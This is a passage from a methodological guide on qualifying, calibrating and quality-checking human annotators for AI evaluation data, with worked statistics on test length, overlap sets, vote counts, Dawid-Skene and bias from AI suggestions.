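With ten items, a pass mark of 80% admits more than a third of annotators who are right only 70% of the time. Raising the mark to nine excludes most of them but also rejects about a quarter of those who are right 90% of the time. Using thirty items improves both figures. *SafeTutors* gives the pass mark as more than 8 of 10 for crowd workers and 8 for everyone else, so it is unclear which of the two ten-item rows applies. It also required 80% agreement with the reference labels on a pilot round, which had 15 items for crowd workers. An annotator with 70% accuracy would pass both an 8-of-10 test and this pilot 11% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy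 would pass both 88% of the time.

The share of weak annotators among those who pass also depends on who applies. Suppose 80% of the candidates for a slice have 70% accuracy and the rest have 90%. After a ten-item test, 62% of those who pass are from the weaker group, and after a 30-item test, 40% are. Slices where qualified people are scarce therefore need longer tests, although project teams are most tempted to shorten the tests for these slices.

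A retest has to use new items, because otherwise it measures memory of the old ones. Even with new items, allowing one more attempt at a ten-item test lets 62% of the weaker candidates through. Retests are also useful when the guidelines change, and hidden checks can monitor accuracy between tests.

### Tests for many slices

Splitting a test among many slices and scoring each one separately loses most of the benefit of the test's length. If a 30-item test has five items from each of six slices and the pass mark is four out of five, a weak annotator has a 53% chance of passing any given slice. Pooling the scores can hide weakness in a slice. If 24 items are general and six are high-risk medical, a person who gets 23 general items and one medical item right passes with 80%.

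The five domains, four languages and three risk levels in the earlier example make 60 slices. Testing each slice with 30 items would require 1,800 items, or 75 hours at the 2.5 minutes that *SafeTutors* reports for an average single-question item. Using short tests for every slice would not solve the problem, because someone with 70% accuracy who takes twelve ten-item tests can expect to pass four or five by luck.

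Testing domain, language and risk separately takes less work than testing every combination. It requires 12 tests and 360 items, and most annotators would need only a few of the tests. But someone who knows medicine and reads Nepali may not be able to judge medical advice in Nepali. A reasonable compromise is to use separate tests for low-risk slices and test the exact combination for high-risk ones.

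The results go into a permission table, which the software that assigns items can enforce. In this invented example, each cell lists the languages in which a person may label.

| Annotator | General, low risk | Medical, low risk | Medical, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, speaks English | English | English | English |
| Nurse, speaks English and Nepali | English, Nepali | English, Nepali | English |
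| Teacher, speaks English and Nepali | English, Nepali | None | None |
| Crowd worker, speaks English | English | None | None |

The nurse got 26 of 30 high-risk medical items right in English but only 21 in Nepali, perhaps because she trained in English and doesn't know the everyday Nepali names for some drugs. Nobody in the table may label high-risk medical items in Nepali, so the project has to hire someone who qualifies, or leave those items unlabelled and report that it did so.

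Who may label an item can also depend on the criterion. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) evaluated Russian-language models with expert panels for different domains. Crowd workers judged general faults such as excessive repetition, while experts judged criteria that require specialist knowledge. The supervisor of each domain wrote an exam for prospective annotators. The paper cites this selection as the reason it used only two annotators per item, so a test that admits weak annotators would do more damage there than in a project with five labels per item.

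### The screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, was less specific to a domain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company selected about 40 contractors for their ability to recognise sensitive content and judge responses. It used four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive
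- agreement with the researchers' rankings of model outputs
- the quality of the candidates' own responses to sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7
- the candidates' own view of which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about

The researchers made the final selection subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% for the two kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written responses. In an earlier summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so if the tasks were comparable, some of the researchers might not have met the 75% cut-off themselves.

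The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3). These figures provide no evidence that screening made the labels more consistent. They don't show that it lowered agreement either, because the two groups may have compared different outputs, and pairs of similar quality are harder to judge.

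The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, so that result didn't depend on the screened labellers' tastes. In another experiment, the researchers split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of the remaining group's. If all five groups had passed the screening, this shows only that the models' predictions carried over to other screened labellers.

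### Experts and crowd workers on the same items

Experts sometimes label much as a crowd does. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant hate speech in TikTok comments, one expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73) and, on average, 84.6% of the individual crowd labels. Majorities also helped in Hartmann's experiment, where the majority vote of the students and self-declared experts was right 86.2% of the time, well above either group's average.

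A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the crowd makes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared expert and crowd labels for emotional-support conversations. Crowd workers found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of the conversations, but experts found one in only 20%, so the two sets of labels must differ on at least 30% of the conversations. In one example, the response included "Being alone is difficult". Experts considered this a weak sign of understanding because it only paraphrased the person's situation, but the crowd's label was "strong".

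In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers used the same codebook as the other human coders but consistently agreed with them less than those coders agreed with each other. Such comparisons do not prove that the experts are right, because experts also disagree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a response soothed the user but 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. A crowd worker who disagrees with one expert about endorsement may well agree with the other.

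### Rating outside one's expertise

A permission table has no effect if annotators must label every item they receive. OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated Google's Gemini had a similar rule until December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidelines. Under the old guidelines, they were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the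 subject.

One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the item to someone better. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work. Engadget doesn't report any measured effect on Gemini's accuracy.

Google's argument holds for formatting, which a person can judge without medical training. The Russian project made the same distinction but assigned the specialist criteria to experts. If a form asks for one overall score, a rater who understands only the formatting has to guess about the medicine. The added note helps only if the developer later separates or removes those ratings. Raters who guess can still agree closely, for example when two annotators both trust the more detailed ibuprofen response.

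### Automated interviews

Some companies that supply expert annotators start with an automated video interview. The news site Bianet reported in 2026 that AI avatars interview applicants for platforms such as Mercor and Micro1. According to the article, which gives no source for this, the avatars assess technical depth but also count filler words, measure speaking speed and infer how logically a person thinks from cadence and pronunciation. People on Reddit who say they have PhDs describe being rejected for no reason they can see, but they aren't a representative sample of applicants.

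If the description is accurate, the interviews could reject the people most needed where qualified labellers are scarce. A Nepali physician who speaks slow, accented English may be an excellent judge of medical answers in Nepali. Mercor's claimed acceptance rate of 1% to 2% doesn't show that the interviews select accurate labellers, because selecting the top 1% on a score unrelated to labelling accuracy is no better than choosing at random. A platform could check by giving the same labelling test to samples of accepted and rejected applicants. If both groups did equally well, the interviews would not be selecting for the skill the project needs.

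### Does selection manufacture agreement?

A test that scores candidates on agreement with the researchers may select people who share the researchers' opinions. Suppose half of all candidates prefer short medical answers, the other half prefer cautious ones, and each person follows that preference 90% of the time. When comparing a short answer with a cautious one, two candidates agree 50% of the time on average. If the researchers prefer cautious answers and use ten such comparisons as a test with a pass mark of 8, almost nobody who prefers short answers passes. Agreement among those who pass is 82%, although nobody has become more careful.

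Filtering can also happen after annotation. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five human labels per task, estimated each worker's competence with a statistical model, and removed unreliable responses from each batch until alpha reached 0.6. Some of those workers were probably careless, but because the data were filtered to reach that alpha, it isn't independent evidence of their quality. The alpha before filtering would be much more informative.

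OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions about difficult cases. In an earlier project, researchers had briefed labellers with about 100 comparisons they had made themselves, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. Selecting experts instead of crowd workers doesn't remove the problem. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as part of its subject rather than as noise.

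A qualification test can be limited to items whose answers the project can justify from a source or a clear rule, such as whether a stated daily limit matches the approved dose. This would exclude items such as whether a short answer is better than a cautious one, unless the guidelines decide it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used a simpler test of four questions, drawn from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. This keeps disputed cases out, but agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct, because those annotators may have shared a mistake. Passing very easy items also shows only that a person has understood the labels. A medical test needs items that are hard for laypeople and clear to specialists, such as a fluent answer with a wrong dose.

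Even a fair test can filter opinions by accident if the people who pass it differ in background from those who fail. A project can check for this by adding a few contested items that don't count towards the score. If the two groups answer these items differently, the test has changed whose preferences the labels represent, and the project can report the difference or recruit more widely.

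## How much labelling should overlap, and how does calibration work?

A second label costs as much as a label for a new item, so most projects have two or more annotators independently label only part of their data, called the overlap set. How they choose this set determines which slices of the data get a usable agreement figure.

| Design | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator labels every item | Agreement between any two annotators, and each one's strictness | Very expensive |
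| A random fraction of items gets a second label | Agreement over the whole collection | Small slices get few second labels |
| Each slice has a quota of second labels | Agreement in every slice | The overall figure needs reweighting |
| All batches share some anchor items | Differences between the people who label different batches | Misses differences that don't appear on the anchors |
| Items get more votes when the first ones differ | Final labels for contested items | Pooling the extra votes distorts agreement |

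In the 350-conversation version of DICES, the safety dataset mentioned earlier, all 123 raters judged every conversation. This is the most expensive design, but it lets researchers drop any rater and recalculate agreement, or compare two groups of raters on identical items. Even with only ten annotators, labelling 50,000 items this way would take 500,000 labels.

Anchor items, which more than one team labels, help separate differences between batches from differences between teams. Suppose one team flags 30% of the January batch as harmful and another flags 20% of the February batch. The February items may be safer, or the second team may be more lenient. If both teams also label the same 200 anchor items and each flags about 60, the batches probably differ. If the first team flags 60 anchors and the second flags 40, the teams differ in how leniently they label. Anchors can link data in different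 languages only through annotators who read both languages, because translating an item makes it a different item.

### Votes added after a disagreement

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected more annotations for contested items. Their dataset has 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents that can draw on a user's emails, calendar and stored memories. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information, whether it omitted something the task needed, and which response was better. Each training item got at least two annotations and each test item at least three, with more if there was no clear majority. Training items received two to six annotations in the end.

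Collecting a third vote only when the first two annotators disagree is a sensible way to spend money on final labels, because a third vote adds little when the first two match. But it makes agreement harder to calculate. Suppose everyone agrees on 80 of 100 items and chooses at random between two labels on the other 20. Two annotators will agree on 90 items on average. The ten split items then get a third vote, which must match one of the first two, so one of the three pairs on each of these items now agrees.

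- The first two votes alone give 90% agreement.
- Averaging over items with all votes included gives (90 + 10 × 1/3) / 100 = 93%.
- Counting every pair equally gives (90 + 10) / (90 + 30) = 83%.

Only the 90% figure estimates how often two people agree. The average over items is too high because a third vote can raise a split item's score, while items with two matching votes never receive a third vote that could lower theirs. The figure from counting pairs is too low because each contested item contributes three pairs and every other item contributes one.

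Tamber and colleagues report 78.1% agreement on preferences, averaged over items. If every item had started with two votes and every tied item had received exactly one more, the first two votes would have agreed on only 67% of items. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the test items started with three votes and some items received several extra ones. A project can keep extra votes from affecting its agreement figure by recording the order of the votes and calculating agreement from the initial ones. It can still use all the votes to choose the final label.

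### How many items does a slice need?

If two annotators label n items and agree on a share p of them, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose a project doubles a random 2% of 50,000 items. That gives 1,000 items, and a language with 1% of the data can expect ten of them, though by luck it might get anywhere from about 4 to 17. With ten items and 80% observed agreement, the margin is about 25 points either way, so the project has learned almost nothing about that language. Solving the formula for n gives the number of items it would need:

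| Expected agreement | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 60% | 93 | 369 | 1,025 |

The slices with the most disagreement need the most items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model judge can replace human annotators, found a similar pattern in 20 datasets. The test's main statistic needed more items to stabilise where human agreement was lower. The paper recommends at least 100 items, which is enough for a pass-or-fail verdict on a model but not for a precise agreement figure.

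The language in the example has only 500 items, so 246 is about half of them. If the project wants to describe only those 500 items, and not future ones like them, about 165 are enough, because the sample is a large share of the items it describes.

Setting a quota for each slice can make a fixed budget more useful. If the 50,000 items fall into 20 slices, the project can label 50 items in each slice twice for the same 1,000 extra labels. At 80% agreement, the margin of error in each slice is about 11 points. That's too wide for a final decision but narrow enough to find a slice where annotators hardly agree. The project could give high-risk slices larger quotas and accept wider margins elsewhere.

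With quotas, the overlap set no longer has the same mix as the collection, so overall agreement has to be weighted by each part's share of the collection. Suppose the project double-labels 246 items in the small language, which makes up 1% of the collection, and 990 in the rest. If agreement is 80% in the small language and 90% in the rest, the simple average over these items is 88.0%, but the correct overall figure is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.9%.

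### How many votes does each item need?

The number of items determines how precisely a project can measure agreement. The number of votes per item determines how far it can trust the average score that the item receives. Spearman and Brown each published the formula for this in 1910:

reliability of the mean of k votes = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, such as a single-rater ICC. The formula generalises the earlier ICC example, in which averaging three scores raised the ICC from 0.50 to 0.75. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a project needs at least 3 × (1 − r) / r votes per item. With r = 0.27, roughly the psychiatrists' pooled ICC, this is 8.1, so the project needs nine votes. With r = 0.60 it needs two. Three votes per item would give a reliability of 0.82 when r = 0.60 but only 0.53 when r = 0.27, so a project may need more votes in its high-risk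 slices than elsewhere.

Because r is unknown at the start, a project has to estimate it in a pilot. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) did this for a benchmark in which AI agents turn a given shape into an original drawing and crowd workers rate the result. From a pilot with 30 drawings, they estimated r at 0.33 for creativity, which would call for seven raters. They planned for the lower end of the estimate instead, 0.21, and hired twelve.

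Adding five raters seems to have been necessary. In the full study, alpha between individual raters was 0.25, compared with 0.31 in the pilot. If r was also about 0.25, seven raters would have reached a reliability of only 0.70, below the target of 0.75, while twelve would have reached 0.80. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report 0.80, but they used a form of the ICC that ignores differences in raters' strictness, which their pilot counted as error. The five additional raters increased the number of creativity ratings from 21,000 to 36,000.

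Adding annotators can't make up for information that none of them has. In *PrivacyAlign*, kappa for omissions was only 0.12. Tamber and colleagues attribute this largely to how rarely annotators marked an omission, but at the reported rate of 16.5%, a kappa of 0.12 means that a second annotator confirmed only about 27% of them. The annotators saw the two responses but not the emails and memories behind them, so even a larger group could hardly have noticed a fact that both responses left out.

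Averaging doesn't settle disagreements of principle either. Suppose half of all psychiatrists give a response a 4 for boundaries because it recommends professional help, and the other half give it a 2 because it never says that it comes from an AI. The mean over a large balanced panel is 3, a score that nobody gave. If 70% of the panel holds the first view, the mean is 3.4, and if 30% does, it is 2.6. Adding raters from the same pool makes the mean more stable, and the high reliability calculated with Spearman-Brown is correct, but the mean still depends on whom the project recruited.

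### More items or more raters?

A project that can pay for 1,000 labels could collect one label on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. A group at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied this choice for evaluations that test which of two models better matches human judgement.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings from statistical distributions fitted to real datasets. One simulated model drew its ratings from the same distribution as the humans, and the other drew from a slightly different one. They checked how often a significance test detected the difference between the two models. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 raters per item when the metric was the distance from the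 mean human rating.

Those 25,000 labels are far more than most projects can afford. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that far fewer can be enough for data with separate categories, such as toxic and not toxic. For each of its five datasets, 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten raters per item. That is a generous standard, because a project usually chooses its metric for reasons other than how few labels it requires.

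The best way to split the budget between items and raters also depends on the metric. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise collecting more items if the metric compares a model with the majority label, and more raters per item if it accounts for the full range of opinion. If nine of ten people call a comment toxic, a majority of three raters will usually call it toxic too, but three votes can't reliably distinguish a 90% share from a 70% share.

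These simulations treated each rating as coming from a different person. In real projects the same person labels many items, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. If one person labels 20 items and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average error is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be with 20 different people. A thousand such labels carry about as much information as 345 independent ones.

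Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They built artificial test sets by resampling real ratings, either drawing new raters for every item or keeping the same raters across items so that their habits carried over. They then altered a random 30% of one model's responses and looked for the smallest budget at which they could detect the change. In the table, "distribution" means the average gap between the model's and the humans' label shares.

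| Dataset and metric | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, majority label | 500 labels, 1 per item | 2,500 labels, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, distribution | 500 labels, 9 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |
| DICES, majority label | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 5,000 labels, 40 per item |
| DICES, distribution | 1,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |

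The required budget grew fivefold for majority labels in the toxicity data. In DICES, the budget stayed the same at this level of damage, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for distributions. With only 20% of the responses altered, the DICES budget for distributions rose from 1,000 to 2,500 labels. For majority labels, the budget was 25,000 with new raters, and 50,000 wasn't enough with the same raters.

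The direction of the effect is convincing, but the multiples are rough. The researchers tried only nine budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the "fivefold" increase could be anything from twofold to tenfold. The toxicity dataset also has only five ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 reuses the same five ratings. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that this oversampling is a poor substitute for more real raters.

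Not every task needs ten or more annotators per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) studied how many annotators per item a model needs to learn the spread of human labels. On a larger version of DICES, one measure reached 90% of its final level with three annotators. The paper suggests this may be because the task had only two labels.

To measure agreement, it is usually better to collect a few votes on each of many items. In the example with 80% clear and 20% random items, 1,000 labels can provide two votes on 500 items, for a margin of 2.6 points, or ten votes on 100 items, for a margin of 4.0 points. Ten votes per item produce many more pairs of votes, but from fewer items. A project that needs both an agreement figure and the spread of opinion could collect two votes on most of the overlap set and ten on a small, randomly chosen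 part of it.

### A calibration round step by step

More labels make an agreement figure more precise, but they don't make annotators agree. A calibration round looks for the causes of disagreement and removes those that better guidelines can remove. With four annotators in a high-risk medical slice, it could work like this:

1. The coordinator draws 60 items from the slice. The annotators label them without talking to each other and write a short reason for each label.
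2. The coordinator lists the items with split votes and compares how often each annotator used each label. Someone who calls 45% of the items harmful when the others call 30% harmful probably has a different threshold.
3. The annotators discuss the split items with their written reasons in front of them. They decide whether each split came from a slip, a missing fact, a gap in the guidelines or a difference of principle.
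4. The coordinator closes the gaps. A new rule might say that an answer fails if it recommends a drug without its daily limit, with one example that passes and one that fails.
5. The annotators independently label 60 new items from the same slice, and the project calculates agreement on these.
6. If agreement is high enough, normal labelling starts. If not, the team discusses the new splits and tests the next revision on another fresh set.

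After a calibration meeting, agreement has to be measured on new items because the annotators have just settled the old ones together. Two people who agreed on 70% of the first set might agree on 98% of it after the meeting but on only 75% of the next set. The 75% is the better estimate of how often they will agree on the rest of the slice, because the 98% reflects their memory of the discussion.

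One round is rarely enough to prove that the guidelines have improved. If two annotators agree on 70% of the first 60 items and 80% of the next 60, the margin of error on that 10-point gain is about 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gain, the project would need about 290 items before the discussion and 290 after it. With small samples, a list of what caused the disagreements is therefore more useful than the change in the agreement rate. If five disagreements came from one missing rule, and annotators agree on all similar items in a fresh set once the rule is added, the rule is probably working.

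Discussion can also raise agreement by spreading a mistake. If the most senior annotator speaks first and misremembers the daily limit, the others may adopt the wrong figure and repeat the error in later labels. This is less likely if annotators write down their reasons before the meeting, because each has already taken a position. The coordinator should also check any new factual rule against a reliable source before adding it to the guidelines.

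Some disagreement will remain after every round of calibration. The three psychiatrists still disagreed about boundaries after their practice session. Further rounds might have pressured one of them to give in without changing anyone's mind. Items that raters still disagree on need a rule for making the final decision rather than more training.

A pilot can also reveal faults in the labelling form. Tamber and colleagues held practice runs and three small studies with five annotators each. They then set a minimum length for written reasons, added warnings about contradictory answers, simplified the instructions and gave each annotator fewer items.

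### Checking for drift

Annotators can change their standards over months of work without noticing. Someone who reads hundreds of violent responses may start to find the milder ones harmless. The project can't detect this from label rates alone, because the items change too. If it gives annotators the same anchor items every few weeks, it can compare each person's labels with their earlier ones.

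Suppose an annotator labels 50 anchors in January and again in March, and changes ten labels. If five go from safe to harmful and five from harmful to safe, the annotator is inconsistent but has the same threshold for harm. If nine of the ten go from safe to harmful, the threshold has probably moved, since random changes would be this lopsided only about 2% of the time.

Annotators can drift without any change in how often they agree. If the whole team becomes more lenient at the same pace, its members agree as often in March as they did in January, but the labels from the two months no longer mean the same thing. After a deliberate change in the guidelines, labels on the anchors are meant to shift, so the project should collect new reference labels and decide whether to relabel older items. Rotating the anchors and mixing them with ordinary items also helps, because an annotator who recognises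 an anchor may repeat the old answer.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene published an alternative in 1979 that estimates the correct labels and the annotators' errors together. Each annotator gets an error table, which lists how often they give each label when the correct label is "harmful" and when it is "safe". The procedure has three steps:

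1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the correct label of each item.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each annotator's error table and how common each label is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors. Return to step 2 and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item is harmful is proportional to the share of harmful items multiplied by the probability of each vote if the item is harmful. The calculation for "safe" has the same form. Suppose 20% of items are harmful. Annotator A catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. A calls an item harmful, and B and C call it safe:

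harmful: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

safe: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0130

The probability that the item is harmful is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0130), or 69%, even though the majority called it safe. A's flag outweighs the other two labels because A rarely flags a safe item, and the other two annotators miss 40% of the harmful ones.

A project with several slices may need more than one error table per annotator. The nurse in the earlier example scored 87% on high-risk medical items in English and 70% in Nepali. A pooled table would put her accuracy at 78%, too low for English and too high for Nepali. A separate table for each slice fixes this but needs more data. If a slice has 60 double-labelled items and 20% of them are harmful, each annotator's catch rate is based on about 12 items.

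Pooling can also make annotators look accurate when they are only guessing from the topic. In the weapons and cooking example, annotators called 90% of the weapons items and 10% of the cooking items harmful, whatever the question was. With three such annotators, the method would separate the weapons items from the cooking items, treat the two groups as harmful and safe, and estimate that each annotator is 90% accurate.

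The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent among items with the same correct label. It fails when annotators share a bias. Suppose 100 items are harmful, and 40 of these are detailed answers with a wrong dose. Three annotators each catch 95% of the 60 obvious cases but only 5% of the wrong doses, because they trust detailed answers. Their real catch rate is 59%. The method only has the annotators' labels to work from, so it labels nearly all of the 40 wrong-dose answers safe and estimates a catch rate of about 95%. If a pharmacist joins the team and flags the wrong doses, the method will tend to count those flags as false alarms. The project therefore needs some items whose correct labels it has verified independently of the annotators.

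### Keeping the votes independent

Showing annotators the same suggestion can affect their agreement figures even if they work alone. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, shown as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

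Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. With text suggestions, the number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, so a researcher studying why people got vaccinated could have drawn a different conclusion from the same conversations.

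The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 gained about as much from its own suggestions. The experiment had no expert answer key, so it can't show whether the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to consider, some annotators may have overlooked labels that the suggestions rightly pointed out, but an evaluation of GPT-4 still can't rely on labels that GPT-4 helped to write.

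Simple attention tests wouldn't have caught the problem. Annotators got about 12% of the comprehension questions wrong, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The suggestions didn't save time.

Suppose two annotators see the same suggested label for each item, accept it 80% of the time, and otherwise choose between two labels at random. Each matches the suggestion 90% of the time, so they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the items without judging any of them. Under both Spearman-Brown and the Dawid-Skene method, those matches would count as evidence that the annotators are reliable.

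A project can still use AI assistance if it collects the original vote first. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators submitted their labels and a written explanation before they saw an AI-generated comparison of the two responses. The comparison listed what information each response contained but didn't judge whether sharing it was appropriate. Annotators could then correct an oversight. Agreement should be calculated from the labels they submitted before seeing the comparison, because the same comparison influenced the revised ones. Extra votes collected after a split need the same caution, because an annotator who knows that an item is contested may look harder for a problem than the first two did.

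## What can hidden checks detect?

A hidden check can show which of two disagreeing annotators was wrong, or whether either had read the item, because the project team knows the answer in advance. The overlap set can't show this. Annotators may fail a check because they were careless, misunderstood the guidelines or lacked the necessary knowledge, and different checks detect different faults.

| Check | Example | Fault it mainly detects |
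|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | The text of the item tells the annotator to choose "harmful" | Not reading the item |
| Attention test | Only one of four responses has anything to do with the prompt | Carelessness |
| Item with a known answer | A fluent response gives twice the approved dose of ibuprofen | Misunderstood guidelines or missing knowledge |
| Repeated item | An item that the annotator already labelled three weeks ago | Inconsistency with oneself |

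Careless annotators also miss wrong doses, so a project learns most by combining easy and hard checks. An annotator who passes every attention test but misses wrong doses is reading the items and needs either clearer guidelines or different work.

For repeated items, the project compares the new label with the annotator's own earlier one, not with an answer key, so an annotator who always overlooks wrong doses will pass. Repeats still help explain why annotators disagree. Suppose two psychiatrists give the same label to 60% of responses. If each repeats their own earlier label only 65% of the time, inconsistency accounts for most of the disagreement, since two equally inconsistent people with identical standards would match on only about 65%. If each repeats it 95% of the time, they have stable but different standards.

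### Why the answer has to be clear-cut

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of German TikTok comments, six annotators read a comment saying that the AfD, a far-right party, is against criminal Ukrainians. All six agreed that it referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. If the project had used this comment as a check and treated the majority's answer as correct, two careful readers would have failed.

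A few checks like this could remove everyone who holds the minority view. Agreement would rise without anyone labelling more carefully, as it would with a qualification test that selects for opinions, and the project would lose the evidence that people read these comments differently.

The answer to a check should follow from a reliable source, an explicit rule in the guidelines or the way the project built the item. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025), a study of whether model judges favour their own outputs, made checks for its human annotators by pairing ordinary responses with the wrong prompts, reversing the word order within sentences or deleting up to a third of the characters. Items on which many annotators have agreed almost unanimously can also serve as checks, if someone has verified the answer.

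A project can test a new check on 20 annotators it knows to be careful. If each has a 1% chance of failing a sound check, the chance that two or more fail is only about 2%. Two failures are therefore a good reason to look for a fault in the check.

### Why agreement figures leave checks out

Checks are easier than ordinary items, so including them in the agreement calculation makes agreement look better than it is. In the earlier example with 100 general questions, two annotators agreed on 94 but had a kappa of only 0.37. Suppose the project adds ten obviously harmful checks and both annotators label all of them correctly. Observed agreement rises only from 94.0% to 94.5%, but kappa rises to 0.77 because the harmful label is no longer rare. The annotators are no better at finding the harmful items among the original 100.

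The distortion also differs between slices. A project that sensibly places more checks among its high-risk items would inflate agreement most for those items, where an overestimate is most harmful. It should remove the checks before calculating agreement and report the pass rate for each slice separately.

### The attention tests in Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that a team led by Meta researchers collected from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team told annotators to choose the best of four responses based only on their personal opinion. Disagreement therefore didn't indicate poor work, so the researchers needed checks that didn't depend on opinion.

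During training in 2025, each annotator completed ten tasks, and 9.4% of all training tasks were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project. One response was an essay, and the others were a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests.

They also set a rule for each queue, a group of 500 annotators from one country and language. A queue could move on to the main collection only when its members had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its written explanations as medium or high quality.

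The queue rule checks each slice separately. For example, all annotators received the task instructions in English, so those in a Hindi queue might have misunderstood them while those in the French queue did well. A single pass rate for the whole project could hide this, just as an overall agreement figure can hide a weak slice.

The tests were better suited to judging queues than individuals. With ten tasks each and 9.4% of them tests, a queue of 500 people took about 470 tests, enough to measure an 85% pass rate to within about 3 points. But each person saw fewer than one test on average. If the platform distributed the tests at random, only about 24% of people saw the two or more needed to be removed for failing twice. Someone who picked one of the four responses at random would fail 75% of tests on average, but would be removed only about 15% of the time. A queue could also reach 85%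 with a fifth of its members choosing at random, as long as everyone else passed every test.

Other checks must have caught many of the poor annotators. In the main collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. Zhang and colleagues removed people whose explanations were repeatedly poor, pasted or apparently written with AI. Altogether, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks, so this figure is not a count of failed attention tests. They say they mainly tried to improve quality by giving annotators more guidance.

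### Careful annotators who still disagree

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used instructed responses, checks that told annotators how to answer the study's two questions, which asked whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. There were about 10 checks per 100 items in the qualification test, 5 in the pilot and 3 in the main round. With only three checks, one wrong answer put one of the eight recruits below the 80% pass mark.

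Another recruit passed the checks but had a mean kappa of 0.13 with the other annotators on the question about negative portrayal. The researchers excluded this person too. The checks suggested that the recruit was reading the comments, but they couldn't show whether the low kappa came from misunderstood guidelines or a different view of what counts as hostile. Comments whose answers followed directly from the guidelines would have helped distinguish the two.

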